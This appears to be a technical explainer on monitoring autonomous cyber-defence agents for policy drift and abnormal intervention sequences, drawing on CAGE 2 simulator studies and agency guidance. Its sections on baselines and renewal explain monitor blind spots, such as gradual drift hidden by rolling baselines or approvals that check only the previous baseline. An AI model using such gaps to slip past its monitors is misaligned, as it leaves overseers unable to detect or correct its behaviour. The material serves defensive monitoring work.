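# Monitoring Autonomous Cyber Defenders for Policy Drift and Abnormal Intervention Sequences

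## What an autonomous cyber defender does and what its monitor watches

An autonomous cyber defender is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a computer network without a person approving each one. It may cut a machine off from the network, delete malware from it, or wipe it and restore it from a clean copy. These actions are interventions because they change the network, unlike reading a log. Most research defenders are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software plays many rounds in a simulated environment and adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the defender observes to an action or to a probability for each possible action.

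A monitor is a separate program that reads the defender's record (what it observed, what it did, what happened next) and alerts people when that record departs from what they approved. An intrusion detector, by contrast, looks for attackers. People cannot do the monitor's job just by reading the record themselves. In its guidance, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than humans can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

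### The CAGE 2 network

Much of the research uses one small simulated network, built for a public competition, CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 2. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. The network supports a factory and has three subnets. Subnet 1 holds ordinary user machines. Subnet 2 holds the servers those users depend on, plus the machine the defender works from. Subnet 3 holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which has to keep running for the factory to function.

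The simulated attacker is the red agent and the simulated defender is the blue agent. Red starts every episode (one bounded run, of 30, 50 or 100 steps in the competition) with full control, or root access, on one user machine. From there it has to find other machines, find the services they run, exploit a weakness in one of them, raise its access to root, and finally use an action called Impact to disrupt the operational server. Blue takes one action per step from this list:

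| Action | Effect | Changes the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Nothing | No |
| Monitor | Sweeps the whole network for activity | No |
| Analyse | Examines one machine in depth | No |
| Decoy (eight types) | Sets up a fake service on one machine to slow the attacker | Yes |
| Remove | Clears the attacker from one machine, but fails if the attacker already has root | Yes |
| Restore | Returns one machine to a clean state, even if the attacker has root | Yes |

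The defender has 145 choices at every step. Sleep and Monitor need no target, and each of the other eleven actions (counting each decoy type separately) can be applied to any of thirteen machines. CAGE 2 has no action for isolating a machine, so its results provide no direct evidence about isolation, which is among the most common interventions on real networks.

Red follows fixed rules. The B-line attacker starts with knowledge of the network and takes the shortest path to the operational server. The Meander attacker starts without that knowledge and tries to gain root on every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third attacker, also named Sleep, never attacks, which tests whether the defender can leave a healthy network alone.

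Blue chooses its actions from signs of the attacker's position and never sees the full state of the network. In the standard version, it gets two facts about each machine: whether red scanned or exploited it in the last turn, and whether, and how far, red has compromised it. How limited this view is remains somewhat unclear, because Kiely and colleagues class the game as partially observable, while Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, say that the simulator by default shows the defender every action the attacker takes. Oesch and colleagues added adjustable detection rates and tried values they considered realistic, such as a 50% chance of noticing a new user account and 5% for a new session. The defender's performance depended heavily on those rates. A policy trained with full visibility may therefore fail on a real network, where most of the attacker's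 moves trigger no alert.

The score that training tries to raise is the reward. At each step it is

R = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I

where H is the number of user or operational hosts on which red has root, S is the number of servers on which red has root, B is 1 if blue used Restore in that step, and I is 1 if red's Impact succeeded. The "−1" excuses the machine red holds from the start, because blue cannot clear it. The best possible score is zero.

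If red has root on three hosts, one of them a server, while blue restores another machine, the reward for that step is −0.1 × 2 − 1 − 1 − 0 = −2.2. If red also succeeded with Impact, the reward would be −12.2. These weights shape which actions a trained defender learns to prefer. An infected user machine takes ten steps to reduce the reward by as much as a single Restore, so leaving it alone for a while can be good play. An infected server reduces the reward by that much in one step. An observer who didn't know the weights might mistake the defender's neglect of the user machine for a fault.

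Nobody can calculate this reward on a live network, because it requires knowing exactly which machines the attacker controls. That information is available only in the simulator. A monitor for a live defender would have to rely on measurable outcomes instead, such as service downtime or the number of machines that need cleaning twice.

### Three kinds of defender

A defender with a frozen policy is the simplest to monitor. Its neural network stays the same once training ends and the owners approve it. The plain single-network entries to CAGE Challenge 2 worked this way, with one network playing all nine combinations of attacker and episode length. A frozen policy can still vary its behaviour. Hierarchical entries, the class that Kiely and colleagues found most capable, contain several networks and a selector that identifies the attacker and hands control to the network trained against it.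 Their style of play can therefore change completely from one step to the next as part of their approved behaviour.

Operators can also alter a frozen policy's choices without changing its neural network. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) blends the trained policy's action probabilities with those of a second policy, which favours the operator's current priorities (confidentiality, integrity or availability of particular servers). The blended probability of an action is (1 − α) times the trained policy's probability plus α times the second policy's, with α between 0 and 1. If the trained policy gives Restore a probability of 0.2 in some situation and the second policy gives it 0.8, then α = 0.5 yields 0.5. An adaptive version switches between the policies as the observed state of the computer network changes.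 Blending lets operators change priorities during an attack without retraining. But the defender in this example would choose Restore two and a half times as often, and a monitor that only checked that the neural network's file was intact would miss the change. Approval therefore has to cover the blending rule as well as the neural network.

A defender that keeps learning is harder to monitor because its behaviour is supposed to change. The monitor has to establish whether somebody would approve a given change, and comparing it with past behaviour is not enough to do that. The argument for such defenders is that networks and attackers change quickly. Oesch and colleagues find it difficult to see how current algorithms could adapt without continuous retraining, either on the network itself or on a shadow copy, and they expect this to cost more than retraining existing security tools. Training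 takes thousands to millions of rounds, each starting from a reset network. The usual neural networks also have inputs and outputs of fixed size, so adding a machine or a defensive action usually means training again from scratch. In the larger networks that Mujtaba and colleagues built, going from 16 to 61 machines raised the number of possible actions from 178 to 673. So in practice even the owner of a frozen defender will replace it occasionally, and each replacement is a new policy that needs its own approval.

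The third kind is built on a large language model, which reads logs and alerts as text and acts through whatever tools its operators connect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with partner agencies, covers systems of this type in general. Such a defender may not have a short numbered list of actions, so its choices are harder to count and compare. Its behaviour can also change during a single long task. According to the technology site DIGIT, the NCSC advised organisations in August 2026 to consider whether important constraints could disappear when the system compresses its working text (its context window) to save space, and to repeat critical instructions where necessary. An instruction such as "never restart the payroll server in office hours" could be lost even though the underlying model had not changed. This example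 is an inference from general advice about agents, which does not report a test on a cyber defender.

### Four changes a monitor may notice

The examples here are invented, on the CAGE 2 layout, except for the competition scores.

Suppose the factory's IT staff install a vulnerability scanner that probes every server at night. The defender begins to see scanning on machines that were previously quiet, and it responds each night with Analyse and decoys. Its policy has not changed, but the situations it meets have, which is called input shift. A new attacker also causes input shift, and the effect can be large. In the competition, one of the entries that used a single ordinary network lost an average of about 30 points over 100 steps against B-line and about 22 against Meander. Another entry of the same type lost about 17 against B-line and about 23 against Meander. Each entry used the same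 network against both attackers. Kiely and colleagues also found that the defenders' strategies, as well as their scores, varied with the attacker.

Policy drift is a lasting departure from approved behaviour in comparable situations. For example, an approved defender might choose Remove 80% of the time and Restore 20% when it sees an exploited user machine where the attacker lacks root. After an update, it chooses Restore in fifteen of the next twenty such cases. The evidence of drift is the higher frequency, since the approved policy also chose Restore in one case in five. The network may be slightly safer, but Mujtaba and colleagues note that each Restore in the simulator interrupts service on that machine for one step, and nobody approved that trade-off. Much of the difficulty is in judging which situations are comparable. If the defender chooses Restore more often because the attacker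 now has root more often, Restore is the right choice and the change is input shift rather than policy drift.

Outcomes can get worse while the defender's inputs and choices both look normal. For example, Remove fails against an attacker with root access, and red's exploit has a small chance of gaining root immediately. If a new exploit gained root most of the time and the defender's sensors did not register the difference, the defender would receive its usual observations and choose Remove as usual, but the machine would stay compromised. Only a measure of results, such as how long machines stay compromised, would reveal the problem.

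An abnormal sequence consists of actions that the rules permit individually. The defender may restore any operational machine, which interrupts it for one step. Restoring all three operational hosts and the operational server in four consecutive steps is a rolling shutdown of the factory, and restoring the same server at every step keeps it permanently out of use. A check that looks at each action separately would approve all of these. Order also matters, because a Restore without any earlier sign of compromise on that machine is odd even if the total number of Restores is ordinary.

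One cause can produce several of these signals together. The night scanner could lead a frozen defender to treat routine probing as an attack, restore servers one after another and lower service figures by morning. Rolling back the policy would not help, because the defender is already running the one its owners approved. They would need to tell the defender about the scanner or retrain it with one present. Attributing real drift to a changed environment is a worse mistake than an unnecessary rollback, because it leaves the altered policy running.

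### How far deployment has gone

In 2024 Oesch and colleagues wrote that autonomous cyber agents were "still not used in practice". They attributed this to the gap between simulators and working networks. They said that real defence has no fixed rules, that networks differ between organisations, and that little research had examined whether the simulated actions would work in a real security team or were the right ones to automate.

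The pressure to automate has since grown. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to numerous incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, toolkits in which AI agents carry out an intrusion. These tools can go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told the site that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. He proposes exposing fewer services to attackers, which does not depend on autonomous defence.

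In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the firm Dariel points out that firewalls have blocked traffic unaided for years and that orchestration tools run predefined playbooks. The new development, in his view, is software that reads context and chooses among actions. He thinks it can isolate a single laptop or block a known malicious domain with little or no approval, but should have less authority over actions that are harder to undo or have wider effects. He suggests that leaders may have to accept that perhaps one or two per cent of automatic actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. This figure is a suggested tolerance rather than a measured error rate.

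The NCSC reaches a similar position by considering risk. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, a post of September 2026, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from the maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems political. Unlike attackers, who can break things freely, defenders need the agreement of everyone whose service might go down. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports the resulting advice, which is to estimate how risky each defensive action is and automate the least risky, often those that advise a person and leave systems untouched. The same ranking could also determine how urgently a monitor alerts. Chismon concedes that the ranking needs research, because organisations cannot yet prove that a supposedly "low risk" action is low risk. As an example, he asks whether AI could analyse traffic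 logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. Without that knowledge, closing an apparently unused route could cut off clients.

The most ambitious official plan is the UK's Cyber Shield, which the NCSC set out in July 2026. Red agents would probe government and critical infrastructure networks for weaknesses and blue agents would defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the networks. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not. The NCSC gave no timeline. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the head of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, had earlier spoken of a capability operational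 within five years, though this reads more like an aim than a schedule.

The British government has so far tried something narrower. In a pilot described in the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, nine public bodies used frontier AI models for a month to search published code for vulnerabilities. The models produced 407 findings for £13,000 in usage fees. Human experts stayed involved in anything that mattered, and a member of one team checked every line before passing a finding on. This was useful defensive work, but no model intervened on a running network. The NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, joint guidance from the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies in August 2026, calls human oversight essential. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC said in late November that agentic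 defence will in time be the best answer to agentic attack and that programmes need time to mature.

Neither the agencies nor the practitioners point to a reinforcement-learning defender of the CAGE 2 type running on a production network. If live autonomy grows along the lines they recommend, the first defenders to need a monitor will probably have a short list of small, reversible actions. Ranking those actions by risk assesses each one separately, so isolating a laptop counts as low-risk and easily undone even though isolating four hundred in ten minutes would close the office.

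## Recording the intended behaviour as a baseline

A monitor can detect a departure from intended behaviour only if that behaviour was recorded beforehand as a baseline. The baseline draws on a written scope and a statistical record. The scope lists the actions the defender may take, on which machines and at what times. The statistical record covers how often the approved policy chose each action in each kind of situation, and what happened next.

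A written scope, like a ranking of actions by risk, covers each action separately unless somebody adds a limit on number or order. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives an example from software built around AI agents, where reading a database may be acceptable but the same read followed by an external message may point to a data leak. A defender that begins to restore machines far more often may also still be taking only actions that the scope permits.

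A statistical record would reveal that change, but it contains only what the policy did, which may differ from what its owners wanted. If the approved policy neglected a server, that neglect becomes part of the baseline. The record also lacks emergencies that didn't occur during recording, so a correct response to a new kind of attack would look abnormal. A monitor therefore needs both sources and has to distinguish forbidden actions from unusual ones.

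### Writing down the scope

Regulators of self-driving cars use the idea of an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt it to cyber defence. Their Security ODD is a set of permitted combinations:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A stands for classes of asset, T for time windows, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for defensive responses. An action has to qualify on all four. Their worked example is for a company's security operations centre:

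| Dimension | Inside the scope | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines, sandboxed accounts | Production access roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change-freeze periods |
| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across a whole organisation, change policy across several |

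Isolating a test laptop during a migration falls outside this scope, although the defender may isolate it at other times. A severe ransomware warning, combined with fresh proof that the system's software is intact, may temporarily widen the scope to include isolating a production machine that is otherwise off limits.

The framework adds four levels of authority. At the lowest, the agent only proposes actions. At the second, it may take actions that it can reverse within a set time, and at the third, high-impact actions that somebody must review afterwards. The fourth level is a halt. Alarms, human overrides and failed update checks move the agent between levels. A monitor would need the current level to judge an action, because an isolation that is in scope now could be out of scope five minutes later. Kang and colleagues also measure human oversight as the probability that a qualified person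 could override the agent within a set time. They would estimate it from acknowledgement logs, tests of the override channel and on-call records.

Nobody has tested this on a working network. Kang and colleagues applied it to two hypothetical failures, and the passes and fails in their audit follow from the assumptions of each scenario. They acknowledge that the thresholds need calibrating against data from real security teams.

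The stories are still useful for finding gaps in a written scope. In one, an agent detects a burst of file renaming on an important server, treats it as ransomware and quarantines the server. The renaming was part of an approved migration, and the quarantine cuts customers off from a service. Kang and colleagues class the quarantine as out of scope and trace the error to the declared scope, which left out the migration window. But a monitor that checked live actions against that document would probably have accepted the quarantine, because the document didn't mention the migration. They propose limiting the agent to advice whenever information about planned changes is missing. The written scope therefore depends on an up-to-date feed from the organisation's change calendar, and the monitor should check that feed as well as the agent's actions.

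Sorting actions by severity is also harder than it looks in the table. In the same story, the agent freezes the account that the server's software uses to log in. The audit treats the agent as operating at the reversible level, but the framework's definitions include freezing such an account on a critical workload as an example of a high-impact action.

In the second story, maintenance puts the clocks out of step and one-time login codes stop working. An agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. The audit finds no maintenance signal and no cap on how many accounts the agent could affect. A statistical record of ordinary weeks would have helped little with the cause, since it would contain no such burst of failures, but it would have shown that the agent had never revoked so many credentials at once.

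Owners can turn much of a scope like this into machine-checkable rules. These rules do not specify how the defender should choose among its permitted actions, so the monitor needs the statistical record to check those choices.

### A record for each policy, split by situation

The CAGE 2 competition gives good evidence that a baseline describes only the policy it was recorded from. Kiely and colleagues compared how often the entries chose each type of action. Agent 1 mostly analysed machines and removed the attacker before it gained root access. Agents 2 and 3 relied on decoys, which take the defender one step to set up and usually take the attacker at least two steps to see through. Agent 2 used four types of decoy and Agent 3 used six.

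Their scores were still close. Over 30 steps against the B-line attacker, all three lost about 3.5 points on average. Over 100 steps against Meander, Agent 1 lost about 16.6, Agent 2 about 19.4 and Agent 3 about 17.7. Entries with the same hierarchical design also learned different strategies. A retrained defender could therefore match the old one's score but work quite differently. Against Agent 1's baseline, a healthy Agent 2 would look faulty after its first few decoys. This is an inference from a simulator, but live networks probably also tend to offer more than one good defence.

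A single policy can also behave differently depending on the attacker and the length of the episode. Agent 2 set up many decoys of one type against B-line, but used a broad range of decoys and chose Restore more often against Meander. Agent 1 used more decoys in short episodes and relied increasingly on finding and removing the attacker in long ones.

A baseline that averages over different attacker behaviours can cause false alarms and also hide real drift. In an invented example, an approved policy chooses Restore in 2% of decisions against a direct attacker and 6% against a wandering one. If four in five attacks are direct, and all attacks last equally long, the overall rate is 2.8%. If four in five attackers wander instead, the rate rises to 5.2%, although the policy is the same. Now suppose the policy drifts, so that the two rates rise to 3% and 9%, in the same month that four in five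 attacks become direct again. The overall rate falls from 5.2% to 4.2%, even though the defender now chooses Restore more often against both kinds of attacker.

The baseline has to hold separate action rates for separate situations, because two defenders may each use Remove 30% of the time while one of them uses it on the wrong machines. A live monitor doesn't know which attacker is present, but it can group actions by what the defender observed: the type of machine, the signs of compromise on it, how many other machines show such signs, and perhaps the time since the first sign, which is the nearest live equivalent to a position within an episode. Kiely and colleagues found that Agents 1 and 5 had very similar shares of each action, but without data on what each agent had observed, they could not conclude that the strategies matched.

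### When operators change the priorities

Mujtaba and colleagues supply a case in which a large change in behaviour is exactly what the operators ordered. In symbols, their blend of the trained policy with a second, priority-driven one is

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

where π_RL is the trained policy, π_align the second policy, a the action, o the observation and α the weight. To build the second policy they score every action by how much it would help the chosen priority on the servers concerned, measure its distance from the best attainable score, and give higher probability to actions at a shorter distance. The adaptive version sets α to 1 when the defender observes damage to one of those servers and to 0 otherwise.

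The tests used a modified CAGE 2 simulator with 16 machines and 200-step episodes. The results below are for the confidentiality priority, against an attacker that wanders the network looking for the critical servers. The reward excludes those servers, so it measures how well the defender protects everything else.

| Defender | Decisions that best serve confidentiality | Reward (higher is better) | Damage to critical servers (lower is better) |
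|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained policy alone | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Second policy alone, α = 1 | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive, α = 0 or 1 | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a confidentiality bonus | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |

The trained policy protected the critical servers no better than a defender that took no defensive action, because its reward did not encourage this. An accurate statistical record of that policy would have treated neglect of those servers as normal. Giving the second policy full control cut the damage by more than half but earned a lower reward than the defender that only monitors. The adaptive version did little better here than a constant weight of 0.5. Its advantage over the constant weight was clearer against an attacker that ignored the critical servers, where it scored −731, compared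 with −804 for the constant weight and −729 for the trained policy alone.

Retraining with a bonus looks like the best choice on these 16 machines, but it performed poorly on larger networks. With 46 machines and availability as the priority, the retrained defender chose the matching action in 6% of decisions, down from 89%, while the adaptive defender stayed at 51%. Owners of large networks therefore have a reason to prefer run-time blending, and their monitors would have to account for it.

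The first column of figures matters most for a monitor because it shows that the share of decisions serving confidentiality rose from none to about half with no change to the trained neural network. The earlier blend raised the probability of Restore from 0.2 to 0.5. If the defender picks actions according to their probabilities, about 50 Restores in 100 comparable cases would be normal with α at 0.5 but strong evidence of drift with α at 0. The list of actions is the same either way, so a monitor can tell the two cases apart only if the log includes α.

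The weight alone doesn't show that anybody ordered the change, since a faulty script could also alter it. The log therefore also needs to record the order, including who changed the weight or the rule that sets it, when, and for what priority. In the adaptive version, a fixed rule sets the weight from the observation, so the monitor can also calculate what α should have been and compare that with the actual value. It has to use the observation that the defender received. In the simulator, the defender noticed a compromise one step after it happened, so a monitor using the true state of the network would find a mismatch at each switch.

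### What to log

The log must record enough about each decision for someone to reconstruct why the defender acted. Kang and colleagues ask for the input alerts and context, model and policy versions, confidence scores, candidate actions, executed commands, human overrides and the state of updates. They also want identifiers for each component, including prompts and plugins. The defender must not be able to rewrite the log, and for high-impact deployments they recommend a one-way data channel.

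*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested defenders on a practice network that researchers can reset to a saved state. Its reinforcement-learning defenders assigned a probability to every action, and the system carried out the most probable one. The probabilities can therefore shift a long way before the defender's actions change. If Remove falls from 80% to 51% while Restore rises from 20% to 49%, the defender still chooses Remove every time. If another two points move from Remove to Restore, it chooses Restore every time. This suggests recording the probabilities in the baseline as well as the actions, because a log of actions alone would give no warning of the change.

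In the same experiment, the defender was asked for a decision only when its record of events had changed since the previous step. A log should distinguish the skipped steps from decisions to do nothing. Otherwise, many skipped steps in a quiet week will look like decisions not to act, and the rate of every other action will appear to fall.

*PocketAgents* (2026) tested language-model defenders that could act only by submitting a report in a fixed format. In 18 trials, the system accepted 13 reports and blocked something in response to each, rejected four as malformed, and recorded one valid decision not to act. A log of executed actions would have left out the four rejections and the decision not to act. A rise in rejected reports could be an early sign that a model or its instructions had changed, though the trials did not examine this.

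Combining this with the requirements of run-time blending gives the following list. The entries on network changes and results are inferences from what a monitor has to compare.

| Field | Why the monitor needs it |
|---|---|
| Time, and whether the system asked for a decision | To count decisions correctly |
| The observation as the defender received it | To find comparable situations |
| Versions of the policy, prompts, tools and written scope | To choose the right baseline |
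| Probabilities or scores for all candidate actions, and the rule for picking one | To detect a shift before the choice changes |
| Blending weight, version of the second policy, and the order behind them | To separate an ordered change from drift |
| Action attempted, and whether the system executed or rejected it | To include failed attempts |
| Level of authority, approvals and overrides | To know whose decision it was |
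| Maintenance, migrations and new machines | To recognise changed conditions |
| Result, such as downtime or renewed compromise | To compare outcomes |

A language-model defender may not provide usable probabilities. Its owners can instead save the text in its context window before each action, including anything kept from the last compression, so they can later check whether the context still contained a particular instruction.

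Kang and colleagues would pass a log if 95% of the required items are available after an incident. This threshold is too lenient for detecting drift, because a log with nineteen of twenty required items would pass even if the missing item were the blending weight.

### How many decisions a baseline needs

The most disruptive interventions tend to be rare, and rare events take a lot of data to measure. Suppose that an approved policy chooses Restore in 1% of decisions and its owners want to know that rate to within 20% of its value, that is, between 0.8% and 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The usual approximation for the number of independent decisions is

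n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

where p is the rate, r is the margin as a fraction of the rate, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.2, n comes to about 9,500, of which about 95 would be Restores. An action that the policy chooses 20% of the time needs only about 384 decisions for the same relative precision.

Independence is the difficult condition to meet because decisions within one attack resemble each other. A defender that has just restored a server, for example, may well restore the next one. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions in each episode and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 decisions per episode and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95 and the required sample grows to about 56,600 decisions, or 566 episodes.

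A live defender making 500 decisions a day would take nearly four months to produce that many, but a simulator can do it easily. Kiely and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes for every combination of defender, attacker and episode length. Splitting the record by situation requires even more data. If a situation accounts for one decision in fifty, collecting even 9,500 examples of it means logging about 475,000 decisions. Most of the record of how a policy responds will therefore have to come from simulated or saved situations, but only live data can show how often each situation arises.

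Owners can reduce the data they need by merging situations in which the policy behaves alike, or by accepting a wider margin for rare actions. Some baselines need little data because the expected count is zero. Almost every CAGE 2 entry achieved a perfect score against the attacker that never attacks, so those entries never used Restore in that setting. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, so 1,000 episodes without a Restore put the chance of one in a quiet episode below about 0.3%. A single unexplained Restore on a quiet network would then deserve attention without further statistics.

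The size of the sample also limits which changes a monitor can detect. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for detecting changes in data streams, points out that 100 samples may be enough to identify one change while 10,000 are too few for another. Smaller changes need more data, and no finite sample will reveal all of them.

### Renewing the baseline

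Networks change, so a baseline recorded in January may describe few of the situations a defender meets in December. An obvious answer is to keep updating it. Hinder and colleagues distinguish reference data that stay fixed until someone resets them, reference data that grow as new samples arrive, and a sliding window that drops old samples as it adds new ones. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) compared each stretch of e-commerce data with both a fixed reference from before any drift and a moving reference, the stretch just before it.

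The choice of baseline matters most when behaviour changes slowly. Suppose a defender makes 10,000 comparable decisions a week, and its Restore rate starts at 1% and grows by 1% of its value each week. The table shows how far each week's rate is above three possible baselines: the rate in week 0, the average of all earlier weeks, and the average of the previous four weeks.

| Week | Restores | Above week 0 (fixed) | Above all earlier weeks (growing) | Above the previous four weeks (rolling) |
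|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 | 4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 19 | 121 | 21% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 52 | 168 | 68% | 29% | 2.5% |

A weekly count of 100 can vary by up to about 20 in either direction by chance. The excess over the rolling baseline stays at 2.5%, well within that range, however long the drift continues. Measured against the fixed baseline, the excess is more than 20% by week 19, and the change is clear by the end of the year.

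This problem has also arisen in intrusion detection. Slides from the research institute SRI describe NIDES, a system that compared each user's recent behaviour with a historical profile, updated the profile daily and aged the older data. The slides list "slowly moving to a new norm" among the ways to defeat such a system, and their possible solutions include tests for trends and fixed prohibitions. NIDES profiled human users, who might shift their habits deliberately, but a policy could drift the same way unintentionally, for instance through a series of small updates.

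*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), which evaluates methods that track a classifier's performance, reports that small windows are better at catching sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while large windows can miss rapid ones. A monitor could use a short rolling window to catch sudden changes and a fixed baseline to catch slow drift.

The fixed baseline will eventually need replacing, and how to replace it depends on what changed. A new policy or blending rule needs a new baseline. If only the network has changed, the owners can record the same policy again under the new conditions and confirm on saved situations that it makes the same choices as before. In both cases, a person should approve the replacement after seeing how far it differs from both the first approved baseline and the most recent one. Suppose the defender restores machines about 4% more often at each renewal.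 An owner who renewed every four weeks and checked only against the previous baseline would approve thirteen such increases in a year, and end up with a defender that restores machines 68% more often than the one originally approved.

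## Detecting situations outside the training data

A baseline covers only the situations that arose during recording. A live defender will eventually meet a situation outside the baseline, and its policy will still choose an action, because a neural network produces an output for any input. A monitor can try to catch this with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which looks for situations unlike the data used to build the policy or the monitor.

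### Defenders on altered networks

Small changes to a network can make a trained defender much less effective. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) tested the six defenders that the researchers' team at Apple had entered in CAGE Challenge 2 on three altered versions of the competition network, without retraining them. In the first version, four user machines swapped names, which also changed the operating system behind each name, and the attacker discovered machines in a different order. In the second, two of the servers in Subnet 2 swapped names in the same way. The third kept every machine as it was but gave the attacker extra routes from the user machines to the servers.

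The table shows four of the six defenders. Each score is the sum of the average rewards against B-line and Meander at all three episode lengths, and a perfect score would be zero.

| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 37 networks (second place in the competition) | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One network trained on a series of attackers | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
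| One network with tuned settings | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| One policy picks the action, another the machine | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

The best defender on the original network lost about three times as many points after either swap. Wolk and colleagues had expected some loss because the simulator gives the defender a row of bits in which each position belongs to one particular machine, so the defender learns about that machine and not about machines in general. They think the server swap did so much damage because decoys depend on the operating system, and the decoys the defenders had learned to place no longer worked. A simple rule that restores machines after an alert scored within a few percentage points of its original result on all three networks, but that original result was a loss of over 800 points.

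Wolk and colleagues consider the swaps less likely in practice than the extra routes, because an organisation usually knows some facts about each of its machines. They also acknowledge that even sophisticated organisations struggle to keep an accurate inventory.

Most of the trained defenders also did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though it was weaker. The team altered Meander so that it could attack machines it had already compromised, which wastes many of its turns. Simple defenders, including one that does nothing, lost fewer points against this version, but five of the six trained defenders lost more. Over 100 steps, the 37-network defender's score fell from −19.5 to −26.8 and the tuned single network's from −22.8 to −37.5. The altered attacker would return to machines it had lost, which the defenders had never encountered in training.

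A monitor that checked each machine's bits separately would probably have found little unusual in any of these tests, because machines were still clean, scanned or compromised, as in training. The tests changed how the attacker moved and what happened after the defender acted. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) states more generally that in reinforcement learning, OOD concerns an agent's interactions with its environment and not data alone.

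### A monitor that looks up each transition

Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a monitor that examines transitions and tested it in the CAGE 2 simulator. A transition consists of the network state the defender observed, the action it took, and the state it observed next. The defender was a behaviour tree, a fixed decision structure that calls trained policies. It had one policy for the B-line attacker, one for the Meander attacker, and a selector to choose between them.

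The method has three steps.

1. **Record.** The defender plays 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker, which gives a million transitions per attacker. This took about 27 hours for each. A state is a string of 52 bits, four for each of the thirteen machines.
2. **Count.** A model called a probabilistic neural network stores the transitions. Given a state and an action, it finds the matching entries and returns every next state that followed, each with a probability. In this use it works much like a lookup table. Each attacker has its own model, and training takes about four minutes.
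3. **Compare.** At each new step, the monitor looks up the previous state and action. If the actual next state is on the list and its probability is above a threshold, the monitor accepts the transition. Otherwise it flags the transition as OOD.

To choose the threshold, the team ran 1,000 new episodes against each attacker and counted an episode as flagged if it contained at least one flagged transition.

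| Threshold | Flags transitions that occur in the record | Meander episodes flagged (of 1,000) | B-line episodes flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 10 times or fewer | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 100 times or fewer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times or fewer | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The second column is calculated by assuming that each probability is a share of all one million transitions. The paper is ambiguous about this, because its definition refers to how probable a transition is in the training data, but its description of the model uses probabilities conditional on the previous state and action. The results fit the first reading much better. If the probabilities were conditional, a next state that occurred even once could have a probability as low as 0.00001 only if the preceding state and action had occurred together at least 100,000 times. A million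 transitions can include at most ten such pairs, and it is hard to believe that every Meander episode included a one-in-100,000 result of one of them.

The jump between the first two rows arises because an episode passes only if all 100 of its transitions pass. If 1.5% of transitions were rare ones, scattered independently, about 78% of episodes would contain at least one, which is close to the B-line result. At a rate of 7%, practically every episode would contain one. The table is therefore consistent with a defender that spends nearly all its time in well-recorded situations but briefly enters rare ones in almost every episode.

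Samaddar and colleagues used a threshold of zero from then on. At zero, the monitor flags only transitions that are absent from the record, so it will miss a dangerous transition that occurred even once in a million recorded steps. They didn't report results for thresholds between zero and 0.00001. On a record of this size, a threshold of 0.000003 would flag transitions seen three times or fewer, which might be a reasonable compromise.

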